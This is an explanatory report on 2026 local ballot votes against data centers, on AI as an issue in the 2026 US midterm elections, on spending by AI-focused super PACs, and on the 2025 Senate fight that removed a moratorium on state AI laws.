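Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, went further than Port Washington by banning data centers throughout the city. Voters approved the ban in June, after the city council put it on the ballot. Residents had objected to the noise, the air pollution and the likely effect on electricity rates. According to the magazine Governing, the measure had no formal opposition because HMC StratCap, the developer of the proposed facility, had withdrawn in March and said it would not take part in the ballot campaign.

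The vote did not directly stop the project. HMC StratCap may have left because it expected to lose, but it might have left anyway for other reasons. The lasting change is that a future council can no longer reverse the ban by itself. Amy Wong, who co-founded one of the groups behind the campaign, called this the main advantage, because developers could otherwise pay to elect friendlier candidates.

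In the same week as the Port Washington vote, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every council incumbent on the ballot, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data center, according to Krawczyk. Both cities are in counties that vote Republican, although at the national level Democrats had led most of the campaigns against data centers.

On November 3, voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers within city limits by two to one and removed the mayor, the vice-mayor and a third commissioner, who had approved a data center for Meta a year earlier (The Highland County Press, *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*).

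Removing officials does not cancel a permit they have already granted, but new members may refuse the next application, and councils in other towns may become more cautious after seeing colleagues lose their seats. Research on state legislators suggests that replacing officials matters more than their fear of being replaced. That fear could matter more here, because city councils are smaller and data centers are a much more visible issue to voters.

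Also that week, someone fired more than a dozen bullets at the home of an Indianapolis council member who had supported a data center. The shooter left a note reading "No Data Centers".

### The 41 measures of November 3

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. The side favoring limits on development won 40 of them. The table uses Bonatesta's categories.

| What was on the ballot | Number | Result |
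|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, for example on large facilities only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules for areas that had none | 2 | Approved |
| Requirement for a public vote on large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
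| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning of land for industrial use | 4 | Rejected |
| Data centers as a permitted use on a particular area of land | 1 | Rejected |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
| Extra review of certain developments | 1 | Rejected |

Harwood, North Dakota, in the last row, is the only place where voters turned down a limit. They rejected a review requirement for some kinds of development, including data centers, which is not quite the same as voting for a data center.

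In total, voters approved 27 restrictions and rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed development. They were not simply voting no on anything unfamiliar, because they voted yes when that meant limiting development. Of the 40 results, 31 had legal force and nine were only advisory.

Residents' petitions put most of the measures on the ballot. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, counted 38 measures for all of 2026 as of September 21. Citizens had petitioned for 31 of them (82%), and local governing bodies had referred the other seven. More measures qualified after that count. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports only that citizens started more than half of the November measures. Some pro-development questions reached the ballot because opponents forced a vote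 on something the council had already approved, so the 13 rejected measures were not all industry attempts to win public support.

Mahoney reports that 77% of voters across the November measures rejected data center development. This figure is a poor guide to national opinion because measures reach the ballot where residents are already angry enough to collect signatures, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio, where nine communities passed versions of the same text. But petitioners often lose elections, so winning almost everywhere by roughly three to one is strong evidence of opposition in the places that voted.

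Their motives probably differed. Angela Huffman, an Ohio farmer who runs the advocacy group Farm Action, worried about farmland. Jamil Davis of Black Voters Matter, who knocked on doors in northern Florida, said that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time. Mahoney connects the votes to a longer struggle over pollution in Black neighborhoods, including the fight over Elon Musk's xAI facility in Memphis, and writes that data centers are more likely to be in communities of color.

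More votes were due in December. Clarksville, Arkansas, was to decide on bonds for two data centers, and Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban.

### Developers with permits

Residents of Trenton, in southwestern Ohio, had to go to the Ohio Supreme Court to get a vote on banning large data centers. The court unanimously ordered the city to let the vote go ahead (Kasler, 2026, *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters*). On November 3, about 80% of voters approved Issue 17, which amended the city charter to prohibit data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts of power. It is not yet clear whether the ban can stop a project that already has its approvals.

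Prologis, a real estate company, was already building one there that would draw 250 megawatts. Giella (2026), in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*, set out the sequence:

- In 2025 Trenton changed its zoning to allow data centers in the industrial district.
- City approvals began in September 2025, and on December 16 the city issued a certificate confirming that Prologis could use the land this way.
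- On April 29, 2026, a resident who lived nearby appealed against the site plan. The city went on issuing permits, and the appeal failed in June.
- On November 9, six days after the vote, lawyers for residents demanded that the city revoke the certificate.
- On November 12 Prologis sued the city in federal court.

Prologis relies on vested rights, which let an owner finish a project that has valid permits once the owner has spent substantial money on it. The company says it has spent more than $42 million. The principle protects people who build in good faith from losing their investment when the rules change, and large buildings would be hard to finance without it. It also means that if residents organize after a permit is granted, the data center may be built even if they win the vote.

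The case was unresolved in early December. Trenton has said it will defend the suit, which means arguing against a project it approved. Nissley (2026), in *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban*, reported that Prologis also calls the amendment unconstitutional. If the court accepts only the vested-rights argument, the 25-megawatt limit would presumably still apply to later applicants.

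Officials in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, applied the same principle without a lawsuit. The city adopted new data center zoning in October 2026. On November 12, its planning commission voted 5–0 to approve a data center because the developers had applied under the old rules. Residents objected. The developers said they would try to meet as many of the new requirements as they could, though they did not have to.

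Even a timely refusal can fail to stop a data center. In 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a large data center. The developer sued, and the township settled and let the project proceed. By June 2026 builders had broken ground on a $16 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle (Obando, 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*). A developer with a project of that size can spend more on lawyers than a small township can, so the threat of a long case can be enough to make the township settle.

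### Petitions that never reached the voters

Collecting enough signatures does not guarantee a vote. Two residents of Wilmington, Ohio, Quintin Koger Kidd and Susan Croutwater, gathered enough for an initiative that would have limited noise, lighting, emissions and water use at data centers. It would also have let residents sue a data center that broke the rules, an idea the pair took from the federal Clean Water Act and Clean Air Act.

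That clause invalidated the whole proposal. *Proposed Data Center Regulations for Wilmington Will Not Be on November Ballot* (2026), from Court News Ohio, the Ohio Supreme Court's news service, explains why. Ohio voters may enact by initiative only what their city has the power to enact, and the court ruled in 2018 that a city cannot create a private right to sue. A 2016 state law makes an entire petition invalid if any part of it exceeds the city's power. The county elections board therefore kept the measure off the ballot, and the court upheld the board's decision on September 18. Justice Patrick Fischer dissented, writing that a court should judge a proposal's legality, and only after voters have approved it. Judge Gerol's approach in Wisconsin was close to the one Fischer described.

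The Ohio Supreme Court blocked a data center ballot measure in Wilmington, but a separate petition had forced a referendum on rezoning four parcels for a proposed $6 billion data center. About 80% of voters rejected all four rezonings. The sponsors of the blocked measure have said they will try again, according to Shakur (2026), in *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*.

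Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists other petitions that ran into trouble by April:

- **Independence, Missouri.** Opponents tried to force a vote on tax incentives for a data center. The city said its charter did not allow a referendum on that subject, and a judge agreed.
- **Joplin, Missouri.** Supporters gathered about 2,800 signatures and needed about 5,000.
- **Marana, Arizona.** The town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. The group that had filed them then tried to withdraw them, and the clerk refused that as well. A second residents' group sued to have the petitions accepted, while a property company sued to have them withdrawn.
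- **Mason, Michigan.** Residents who thought the city's data center rules too weak petitioned for a vote on them. The council repealed the rules instead, and the mayor pointed out that it could pass them again at its next meeting.

Residents who want to use this route would benefit from hiring a lawyer before collecting signatures. The petitions in Wilmington, Independence and Marana failed on legal grounds, although hundreds or thousands of people had signed them.

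### The industry's argument: jobs and tax revenue

Businesses make two main arguments for accepting data centers, and a town that votes no does give something up. The first argument is jobs. About 700 union workers will build the Saline Township campus under a labor agreement, according to Obando. One of the groups that sued Port Washington represents union contractors, who expected to lose work because of the ordinance. But the $16 billion Saline Township project employs about one construction worker for every $23 million spent, and those jobs end when construction does. A finished data center needs far fewer people than a factory of similar cost.

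Tax revenue is the better argument for data centers. A data center has a high taxable value and sends few children to local schools, so it can add much more to a town's income than to its expenses. The amount and timing of this revenue depend on the deal. In Port Washington, most of the new revenue goes to reimbursing Vantage until the tax district closes. In the village of Perry, Ohio, more than 87% of voters backed a rule requiring any data center that accepts tax incentives to take out a bond guaranteeing the local revenue it promises. This measure is one of the 27 restrictions, but it would still let a developer build if the developer is confident in its own forecast.

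The business groups also objected that Port Washington's ordinance reaches well beyond data centers, since its $10 million threshold could cover an apartment development or a new factory. This seems a reasonable criticism of the wording, and residents could have avoided it with an ordinance that named data centers. The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce warned in *Coalition Responds to Court Ruling on Port Washington Ballot Initiative* (2026) of damage to the city's economic health, and the city conceded in court that losing the use of tax districts would probably mean higher taxes. The judge was less sure of the harm and said the election might have the opposite effect from the one the groups feared. Nobody has yet measured the election's effect.

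After the Monterey Park vote, Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, said the result signaled that the area was "closed for business" to data centers and other large projects. The group had a reason to say this after losing the vote, and it gave no example of another company that had stayed away, though developers do pay attention to how a city treats applicants.

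### Where refused projects go

When a town refuses a data center, the developer may build in another town or cancel the project. There is little evidence about how often each happens.

Business groups in Wisconsin predict that projects will move if voters can block tax districts. The Milwaukee association, which is a party to a lawsuit, said "those opportunities will go elsewhere" and warned that the whole state would lose investment if similar measures spread across Wisconsin. HMC StratCap withdrew from Monterey Park, ending its project there, but *Governing* does not say whether the company built somewhere else.

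A proper study would list the projects that developers withdrew after local opposition and check for new applications from the same developer, or for the same customer, over the next few years. It would also need a comparison group, because developers often approach several towns for one project and abandon most of the sites regardless of local opinion. So counting every withdrawal as a victory for residents would exaggerate their influence. No such study seems to exist yet, and most of the votes are only a month old.

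Many rejected projects may well move elsewhere, because a city's ban stops at the city limits. In Ohio, 18 of the state's more than 2,000 cities, villages and townships voted on data centers in November. But sites with land, water and a grid connection are hard to replace, and the delay to Port Washington's power supply suggests that grid connections have become scarce. If many towns near strong power lines refuse data centers, some projects will be late or more expensive, and a few may never happen.

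When a town rejects a data center and it is built in another town, the noise and loss of farmland move with it. Electricity costs may not, because the same utility often serves both towns, so residents who voted no to protect their power bills could still pay for the new lines. Any tax revenue goes to the town that accepts the data center. If developers look for the places least able to organize a petition or pay for a lawyer, local refusals could push data centers toward poorer communities. Mahoney's account of Memphis makes this a serious worry, though it covers where data centers already are, not where refused ones went.

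A statewide limit leaves data centers fewer places to move to, but such limits have been much harder to pass. In April, Krawczyk counted at least 11 states considering a pause on new data centers and expected Maine's bill to become law first, but the governor vetoed it. Voters in some Maine communities then approved three six-month local moratoriums and one partial ban in November.

Ohio campaigners tried to bypass the legislature with a proposed amendment to the state constitution that would prohibit any data center drawing more than 25 megawatts, the same limit that Trenton adopted. They needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1 to put it on the 2026 ballot. It did not appear on that ballot, and the organizers, now called Conserve Ohio, are aiming for 2027. They have also asked state lawmakers for a 12-month moratorium before the end of 2026. The amendment would apply only in Ohio, so a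 developer turned away there could still apply in Indiana.

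## The 2026 midterm elections and AI as a voting issue

Congress and state governments can make rules that apply beyond a single city, but citizens can rarely vote on those rules directly, so they vote for candidates instead. On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. They also ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, running on platforms that took a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

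Voters can use an election to influence AI policy only if the candidates differ on AI and voters know how they differ. Enough voters must also care more about that difference than about the candidates' other differences, and the winner must act on their AI position in office. If any of these conditions fails, an election can change AI policy only by accident or because politicians believe that voters cared about AI.

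### Did the candidates differ?

Before the election, *Newsweek* scored every member of Congress on AI from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). They differed widely only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Party was therefore a useful guide for voters who wanted fewer data centers, but not for those worried about layoffs or safety testing, who had to study individual candidates.

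That effort succeeded in some races. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Michigan, wanted a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California had each sponsored prominent state AI bills (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). All three won. Matsusaka's research on state legislators also supports electing people who already hold a view as the route to representation.

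### What voters heard

Most of the advertising was about data centers and electricity bills. Newsweek estimated that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's ads accused Senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations. Husted had sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for grid upgrades that data centers need, but it did not pass. Brown won the election. Republicans used the issue too. A super PAC (a committee that can spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates) backed by President Trump attacked Democrats for their ties to data centers.

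El-Sayed's campaign raised job losses and linked AI to wages and the cost of living. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard younger union members in Michigan worry about careers they had just begun. But he conceded at a *Newsweek* event that policymakers did not yet have good answers (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Voters could know that a candidate was worried about jobs without knowing what the candidate would do about them.

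Republicans could campaign against an AI company on the issue of children's use of chatbots. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. The law firm WilmerHale found candidates of both parties campaigning on jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026).

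Voters learned much less from the groups that existed to influence AI policy. Curi reported that the two largest networks of AI super PACs spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their television and digital ads mostly avoided AI. Someone who saw one of those ads and changed their vote was probably responding to a different issue.

### How much AI mattered to voters

Surveys give very different answers, depending mainly on whether voters could name several important issues or only one.

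| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How much did AI and data centers matter to your vote for Congress? | 56% said crucial or major (23% crucial) |
| AP Voter Poll | How much did AI data centers matter? | About 25% said crucial |
| NBC, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% said AI data centers |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% said AI |
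| TrueDot.ai, October | Most important issue in your vote | 3% said data centers, 14th of 15 issues |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote? | 1% said AI, the last-placed option |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in your vote, free choice | Under 0.5% said AI or data centers |

An experiment in the TrueDot survey, which OpenAI paid for, helps to explain the gap. The pollster split its sample at random (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked a follow-up question only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported an influence. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but because the split was random, the 24-point difference came from the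 wording.

The 56% in the NBC exit poll probably overstates AI's effect for the same reason. Most voters in that poll called many issues crucial or major factors, including government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%) and the war in Iran (74%).

Opposition to data centers also did not divide voters along party lines. In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most opponents voted for Democrats, but that Republicans who opposed data centers mostly voted Republican anyway. Other issues mattered more to these Republicans than their opposition to data centers.

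A small group of voters can still decide a close race. Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network of safety super PACs, argues that politics consists of assembling intense minorities, and Hashim and colleagues point out that gun safety and abortion have swung elections without ever being a top-five issue for most voters. Data centers look unlikely to have decided the Ohio race, though. Brown beat Husted by about five points, so about 2.5% of Ohio's voters would have had to switch from Husted to Brown because of data centers. If 3% of voters ranked the issue first, as in the national polls, nearly all of them would have had to be people who would otherwise have voted for Husted. New voters could have supplied part of the margin, and Ohioans may care more about the issue than Americans overall.

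The best argument that AI had a larger effect on the election is that voters count their concerns about data centers under other issues. Higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centers in the TrueDot survey, at 23%, ahead of harms from AI itself at 15%. A voter who blames a data center for a higher bill may tell a pollster that their top issue is the cost of living. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes this argument, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also attributes Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about technology.

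Results by candidate do not show whether AI changed votes. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It attributes this to nearly all candidates having turned against data centers, which left little to gain from the subject. Campaigns in harder districts may also have been quicker to feature them. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were AI boosters. That figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, and Republicans were losing for many reasons. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on data centers among battleground voters, but the poll came from Climate Power, an advocacy group, and an advantage on an issue doesn't show how many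 votes the issue changed.

### Georgia's vote on its electricity regulators

Voters can express a preference about AI's costs much more clearly when they are electing someone to an office with only one job. In Georgia, voters across the state elect the five members of the Public Service Commission, which decides what the utility Georgia Power may build and charge. On November 4, 2025, two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, defeated the Republican incumbents Fitz Johnson and Tim Echols, each with more than 60% of the vote. Democrats had not won a statewide election for state office in Georgia since 2006.

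Georgia's election for utility regulators met nearly every condition. The challengers attacked the commission's record on rates, customers could see the result in their monthly bills, and the winners would vote on rates. Data centers were part of the argument because Georgia Power wanted to build heavily to serve them. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that day, and city elections, including Atlanta's, brought many Democratic voters to the polls, so some people were probably voting for a party rather than a regulator.

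The victory gave Democrats two of the five seats, but the commission made its largest decision before the winners took office. On December 19, 2025, it unanimously approved about 10,000 megawatts of new power capacity for Georgia Power, mostly to supply data centers. That exposed other customers to the risk of overbuilding, because a later commission cannot easily reverse approved spending.

The incumbents had made concessions before the election. In January 2025 the commission let Georgia Power set special terms for very large customers, and in July it agreed to freeze base rates for three years. The coming vote may have encouraged both decisions, although the freeze also let the utility avoid a rate case in an election year.

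### What the super PACs spent

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing from investors and technology executives, including the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted light regulation and a single federal law in place of state AI laws. The groups on the other side also had substantial funding. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network, which wants binding safety rules for the leading developers.

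In *The AI factions* (2026), Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, counts $27.9 million in spending from the industry side and $44.4 million from the safety side up to November 6. The safety side includes two groups that focused on defeating industry-friendly candidates.

| Network | Main sources of money | Record in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Technology investors, Greg Brockman | Lost all three competitive races that Gage counts; won mostly in safe seats |
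| Public First | Anthropic, its CEO and its researchers | All four Democrats that Gage names won; four of five Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic party donors | All six of its targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees, teachers' and professors' unions | All five of its targets lost |

The last two groups' perfect record covers ten different candidates, because both groups opposed Husted. Most were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the national swing to Democrats. The exception is Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in a Los Angeles district. That swing can't explain his defeat, though one race is not enough to show that AI money caused it.

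Party explains nearly all the other results. Leaving aside the safe seats where Leading the Future's candidates won, Gage names 13 candidates supported by Leading the Future or Public First. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, won with Leading the Future's support. In South Carolina, where Leading the Future spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million depending on the count, Senator Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, whose ads called her "Data Center Darline".

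Leading the Future had more than $20 million left after the election but had trouble raising more. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the PAC received no new donations in the third quarter and that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. Those employees probably influenced AI money in the election more than almost any voter did, through a channel few citizens have.

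### The primary in New York's 12th district

Leading the Future spent more on a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026 than on any other race. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor signed it in December 2025. Bores ran for Representative Jerrold Nadler's seat after Nadler decided to retire, and became Leading the Future's first target.

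It spent $8.2 million against Bores, almost 30% of everything it had spent by mid-October. Some of its ads attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for immigration authorities, rather than the RAISE Act. Public First's Democratic arm spent money to support Bores. Micah Lasher, another Assembly member and a former Nadler aide, won the primary, which normally decides who goes to Congress in a heavily Democratic district.

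It is unknown whether the $8.2 million in ads contributed to Bores's loss. Lasher had local support unrelated to AI, the field was crowded, and there is no comparable district without the spending.

Leading the Future gained little on AI policy from the result. Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the district's next representative will probably vote much as Bores would have. The RAISE Act remains law. The industry did keep out of Congress a specialist who knows how to write AI bills and would have pushed for them. Voters in the district had almost no way to support weaker AI regulation, because neither leading candidate offered it.

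Campaigns like this one may be aimed at legislators in other states. If a state senator there sees $8.2 million spent against the sponsor of an AI safety law and decides not to introduce one, Leading the Future has succeeded even if the spending swayed no voters.

### Influence through politicians' expectations

Voters can influence policy before an election, because a politician who expects to lose votes over an issue may change position, and the candidates then no longer differ on it. Mamo, who had not seen either governor's internal polls, said that Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, and interpreted this as a response to public resistance. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt approvals of new data centers, and Shapiro won.

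If Mamo is right, opponents of data centers gained something in Pennsylvania whoever won, so convergence between candidates can be a sign of voters' influence rather than a failure of the election. But candidates can abandon concessions they made under pressure after the election, so a written commitment or a bill is better evidence of that influence than a change of tone.

Votes can also affect officials who were not on the ballot, because they look at margins to guess what their own voters will punish. In a state race with 3 million votes and an expected 60% for one side, a single ballot has only about a 1 in 58 million chance of deciding the winner. But if each extra percentage point for the winner made a statewide limit on data centers one percentage point more likely to pass, one ballot would raise the law's chance of passing by 1 in 3 million, about 20 times its chance of deciding the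 race. The one-for-one rate is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. The example shows only that a vote in a lopsided race can matter more by changing what officials expect from voters than by deciding the winner.

Politicians may misread margins of victory, especially when interest groups compete to explain them. A direct vote on a data center is much easier to interpret, so the local results of November 3 probably showed what voters wanted more clearly than any Senate race did. Even a mistaken belief about why people voted as they did can change policy if enough legislators share it.

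### What the new Congress can do

Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, argued the morning after the election that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The polls support the first claim, though some concern about AI was hidden within concern about household bills. The second claim is a forecast. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) gives several reasons for it: Democrats have said that AI is a priority, their majorities reduce the need for compromise, and members of Congress have less reason to fear Leading the Future after its losses. Hashim expects a bill requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models to pass in early 2027.

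On Hashim's figures, Democrats were then on course for as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

The least certain part of the forecast is therefore whether Trump would sign a bill. Hashim thinks he may be more willing to sign after a midterm defeat, especially if AI companies soften their opposition, but admits that nothing about Trump is certain. The parties score similarly on safety and regulation, which makes a bipartisan bill more plausible. A national limit on data centers looks much less likely to become law, because data centers are the subject on which the parties differ most and which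 Trump has defended most loudly.

Congress also has powers that the president cannot veto. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings, demand documents and compel testimony. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, said before the election that the party would call in the heads of AI companies. The Senate can refuse to confirm the president's nominees, including those who would run export controls and regulate the interstate power grid, though temporary officials can sometimes fill the posts. The president also needs Congress to pass spending bills every year, which gives the majority bargaining power.

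Democrats will control both the House and Senate, so they can also block any federal bill that would override state AI rules by declining to pass it, which the president cannot veto.

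## The campaign against federal preemption of state AI laws

Republicans held both houses of Congress in 2025, and by the end of June they seemed to have the votes to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the plan. President Trump and his allies have since tried other routes, but as of early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules.

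### Why it matters which government decides

When no law covers an AI harm, the person harmed usually bears the loss. State laws have shifted some of that burden to companies. Tennessee's ELVIS Act restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent, so singers can refuse permission or charge for it. California's SB 53 requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments, report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, according to Center Forward (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the 2025 federal preemption plan would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars (Bloomberg Government, *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption*, 2025).

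Citizens can also reach state legislators more easily than members of Congress, and some state and local AI rules exist because particular groups campaigned for them. Nashville's country music industry championed the ELVIS Act, and Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, counts facial recognition bans among the gains that campaigners stood to lose to federal preemption.

Companies can influence state governments too. Governors vetoed or derailed several broad AI bills they thought were too hard on the industry, and legislators came back with narrower ones, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In California, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill in 2024 and signed a less strict one, SB 53, a year later.

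### The moratorium in the budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a pause on state AI laws in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing in May 2025. House Republicans then put a ten-year moratorium into the "One Big Beautiful Bill", a package of tax and spending cuts that Trump wanted Congress to pass by July 4.

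Few people noticed the moratorium at first, and Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that serious opposition began only after the House had passed the bill. On June 3, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. She threatened to vote against the final version if the Senate left the moratorium in. Her vote mattered because Republicans had a very thin majority in the House.

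The Senate could pass the budget bill with a simple majority, but its Byrd Rule keeps provisions with no real budget effect out of such bills. To get around this, Cruz turned the ban into a funding condition under which states that regulated AI would lose federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy.

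The change solved the procedural problem but created a political one, because senators from rural states now had to explain to voters why an AI law might keep them from getting an internet connection. Opponents warned that the condition could apply to the whole $42 billion federal broadband program, not only the $500 million of new money for AI (Axios, 2025). More than 140 unions, tech worker groups and other organizations warned Senate leaders in a letter that blocking state and local rules would remove accountability for a technology still in development. Demand Progress, the advocacy group that published the letter, said the broadband condition made the Senate's version worse than the House's (*Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version*).

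### The compromise and the vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been the provision's most vocal Republican critic. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed to a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and artists' voices.

The exemption applied to those laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, argued that the moratorium would therefore still cover many child-safety laws and even the ELVIS Act, which Blackburn was trying to protect. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also rejected the deal, in a statement reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

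On Monday, most observers thought the moratorium would survive. Shakeel Hashim wrote that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight", a remark he recalled with some embarrassment in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* later that week. Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, reconstructed what happened next:

- **8 a.m.** Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, phoned the podcaster Steve Bannon and asked for the first hour of Bannon's show to attack the deal.
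- **After Davis's segment.** Bannon told Blackburn by phone that their audience would support her if she backed out.
- **2 p.m.** Republican lobbyists heard that Blackburn would move to strip the provision.
- **8 p.m.** Blackburn announced that the compromise was "not acceptable". An hour later she filed an amendment to delete the moratorium, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as cosponsor.
- **After 4 a.m. on Tuesday.** The Senate voted 99 to 1 for the amendment.

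The contest had been close before the final vote of 99 to 1. Removing the moratorium took 51 votes, because a tie would have left it in the bill. The 47 Democrats, together with Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, made 50, and Susan Collins of Maine became the 51st vote when she joined the amendment. Supporters of the moratorium hoped Trump would endorse it overnight, but he stayed silent, and the other Republicans then had little reason to defend an unpopular provision that was going to lose. Forty-eight of them, including Cruz, voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

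The bill became law on July 4 without the moratorium.

### Who put pressure on the Senate

Organizers published two counts of what individuals did, and nobody outside their groups has checked either one. Davis said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts with their senators. If all of those went to the 53 Republican offices, each received about 170, well under half of what a congressional office may now get on an ordinary day. Demand Progress (2025) said its campaigns had led more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about "reckless AI policies", but that total covers its AI campaigns in general, not just the moratorium.

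Organized groups also read the text closely and told senators what was in it. The warning about the $42 billion and the objection to "disproportionate burden" both came from advocates and were specific enough for a senator to repeat. Child-safety groups worked alongside parents whose children had died after online harms. One parent, Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers the week before the vote (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Musicians had an unusual advantage because the Republican negotiating the text came from Tennessee.

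State officials were probably the most useful allies of citizens who wanted to keep state laws, because they were experienced politicians from both parties who lobbied for free. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had been Trump's press secretary, led a letter from 17 Republican governors. Inside Privacy counted 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents, though Nguyen counted 37 attorneys general. Many of these officials were defending laws they had just passed. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said her first reaction was that the moratorium would undo a child-protection law her state had recently adopted.

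The support also made it safer for Republican senators to oppose their leaders, because a senator who took the same position as both Sanders and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, would be hard to accuse of siding with Democrats.

### Did the calls matter?

Blackburn publicly accepted a compromise and abandoned it about a day later, so this case has a clear baseline, which most claims of influence lack. The cause of her reversal is harder to establish. Republican staffers and lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the collapse. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, agreed that events had basically gone as the two men described. His organization was on the same side but had no obvious reason to give them the credit.

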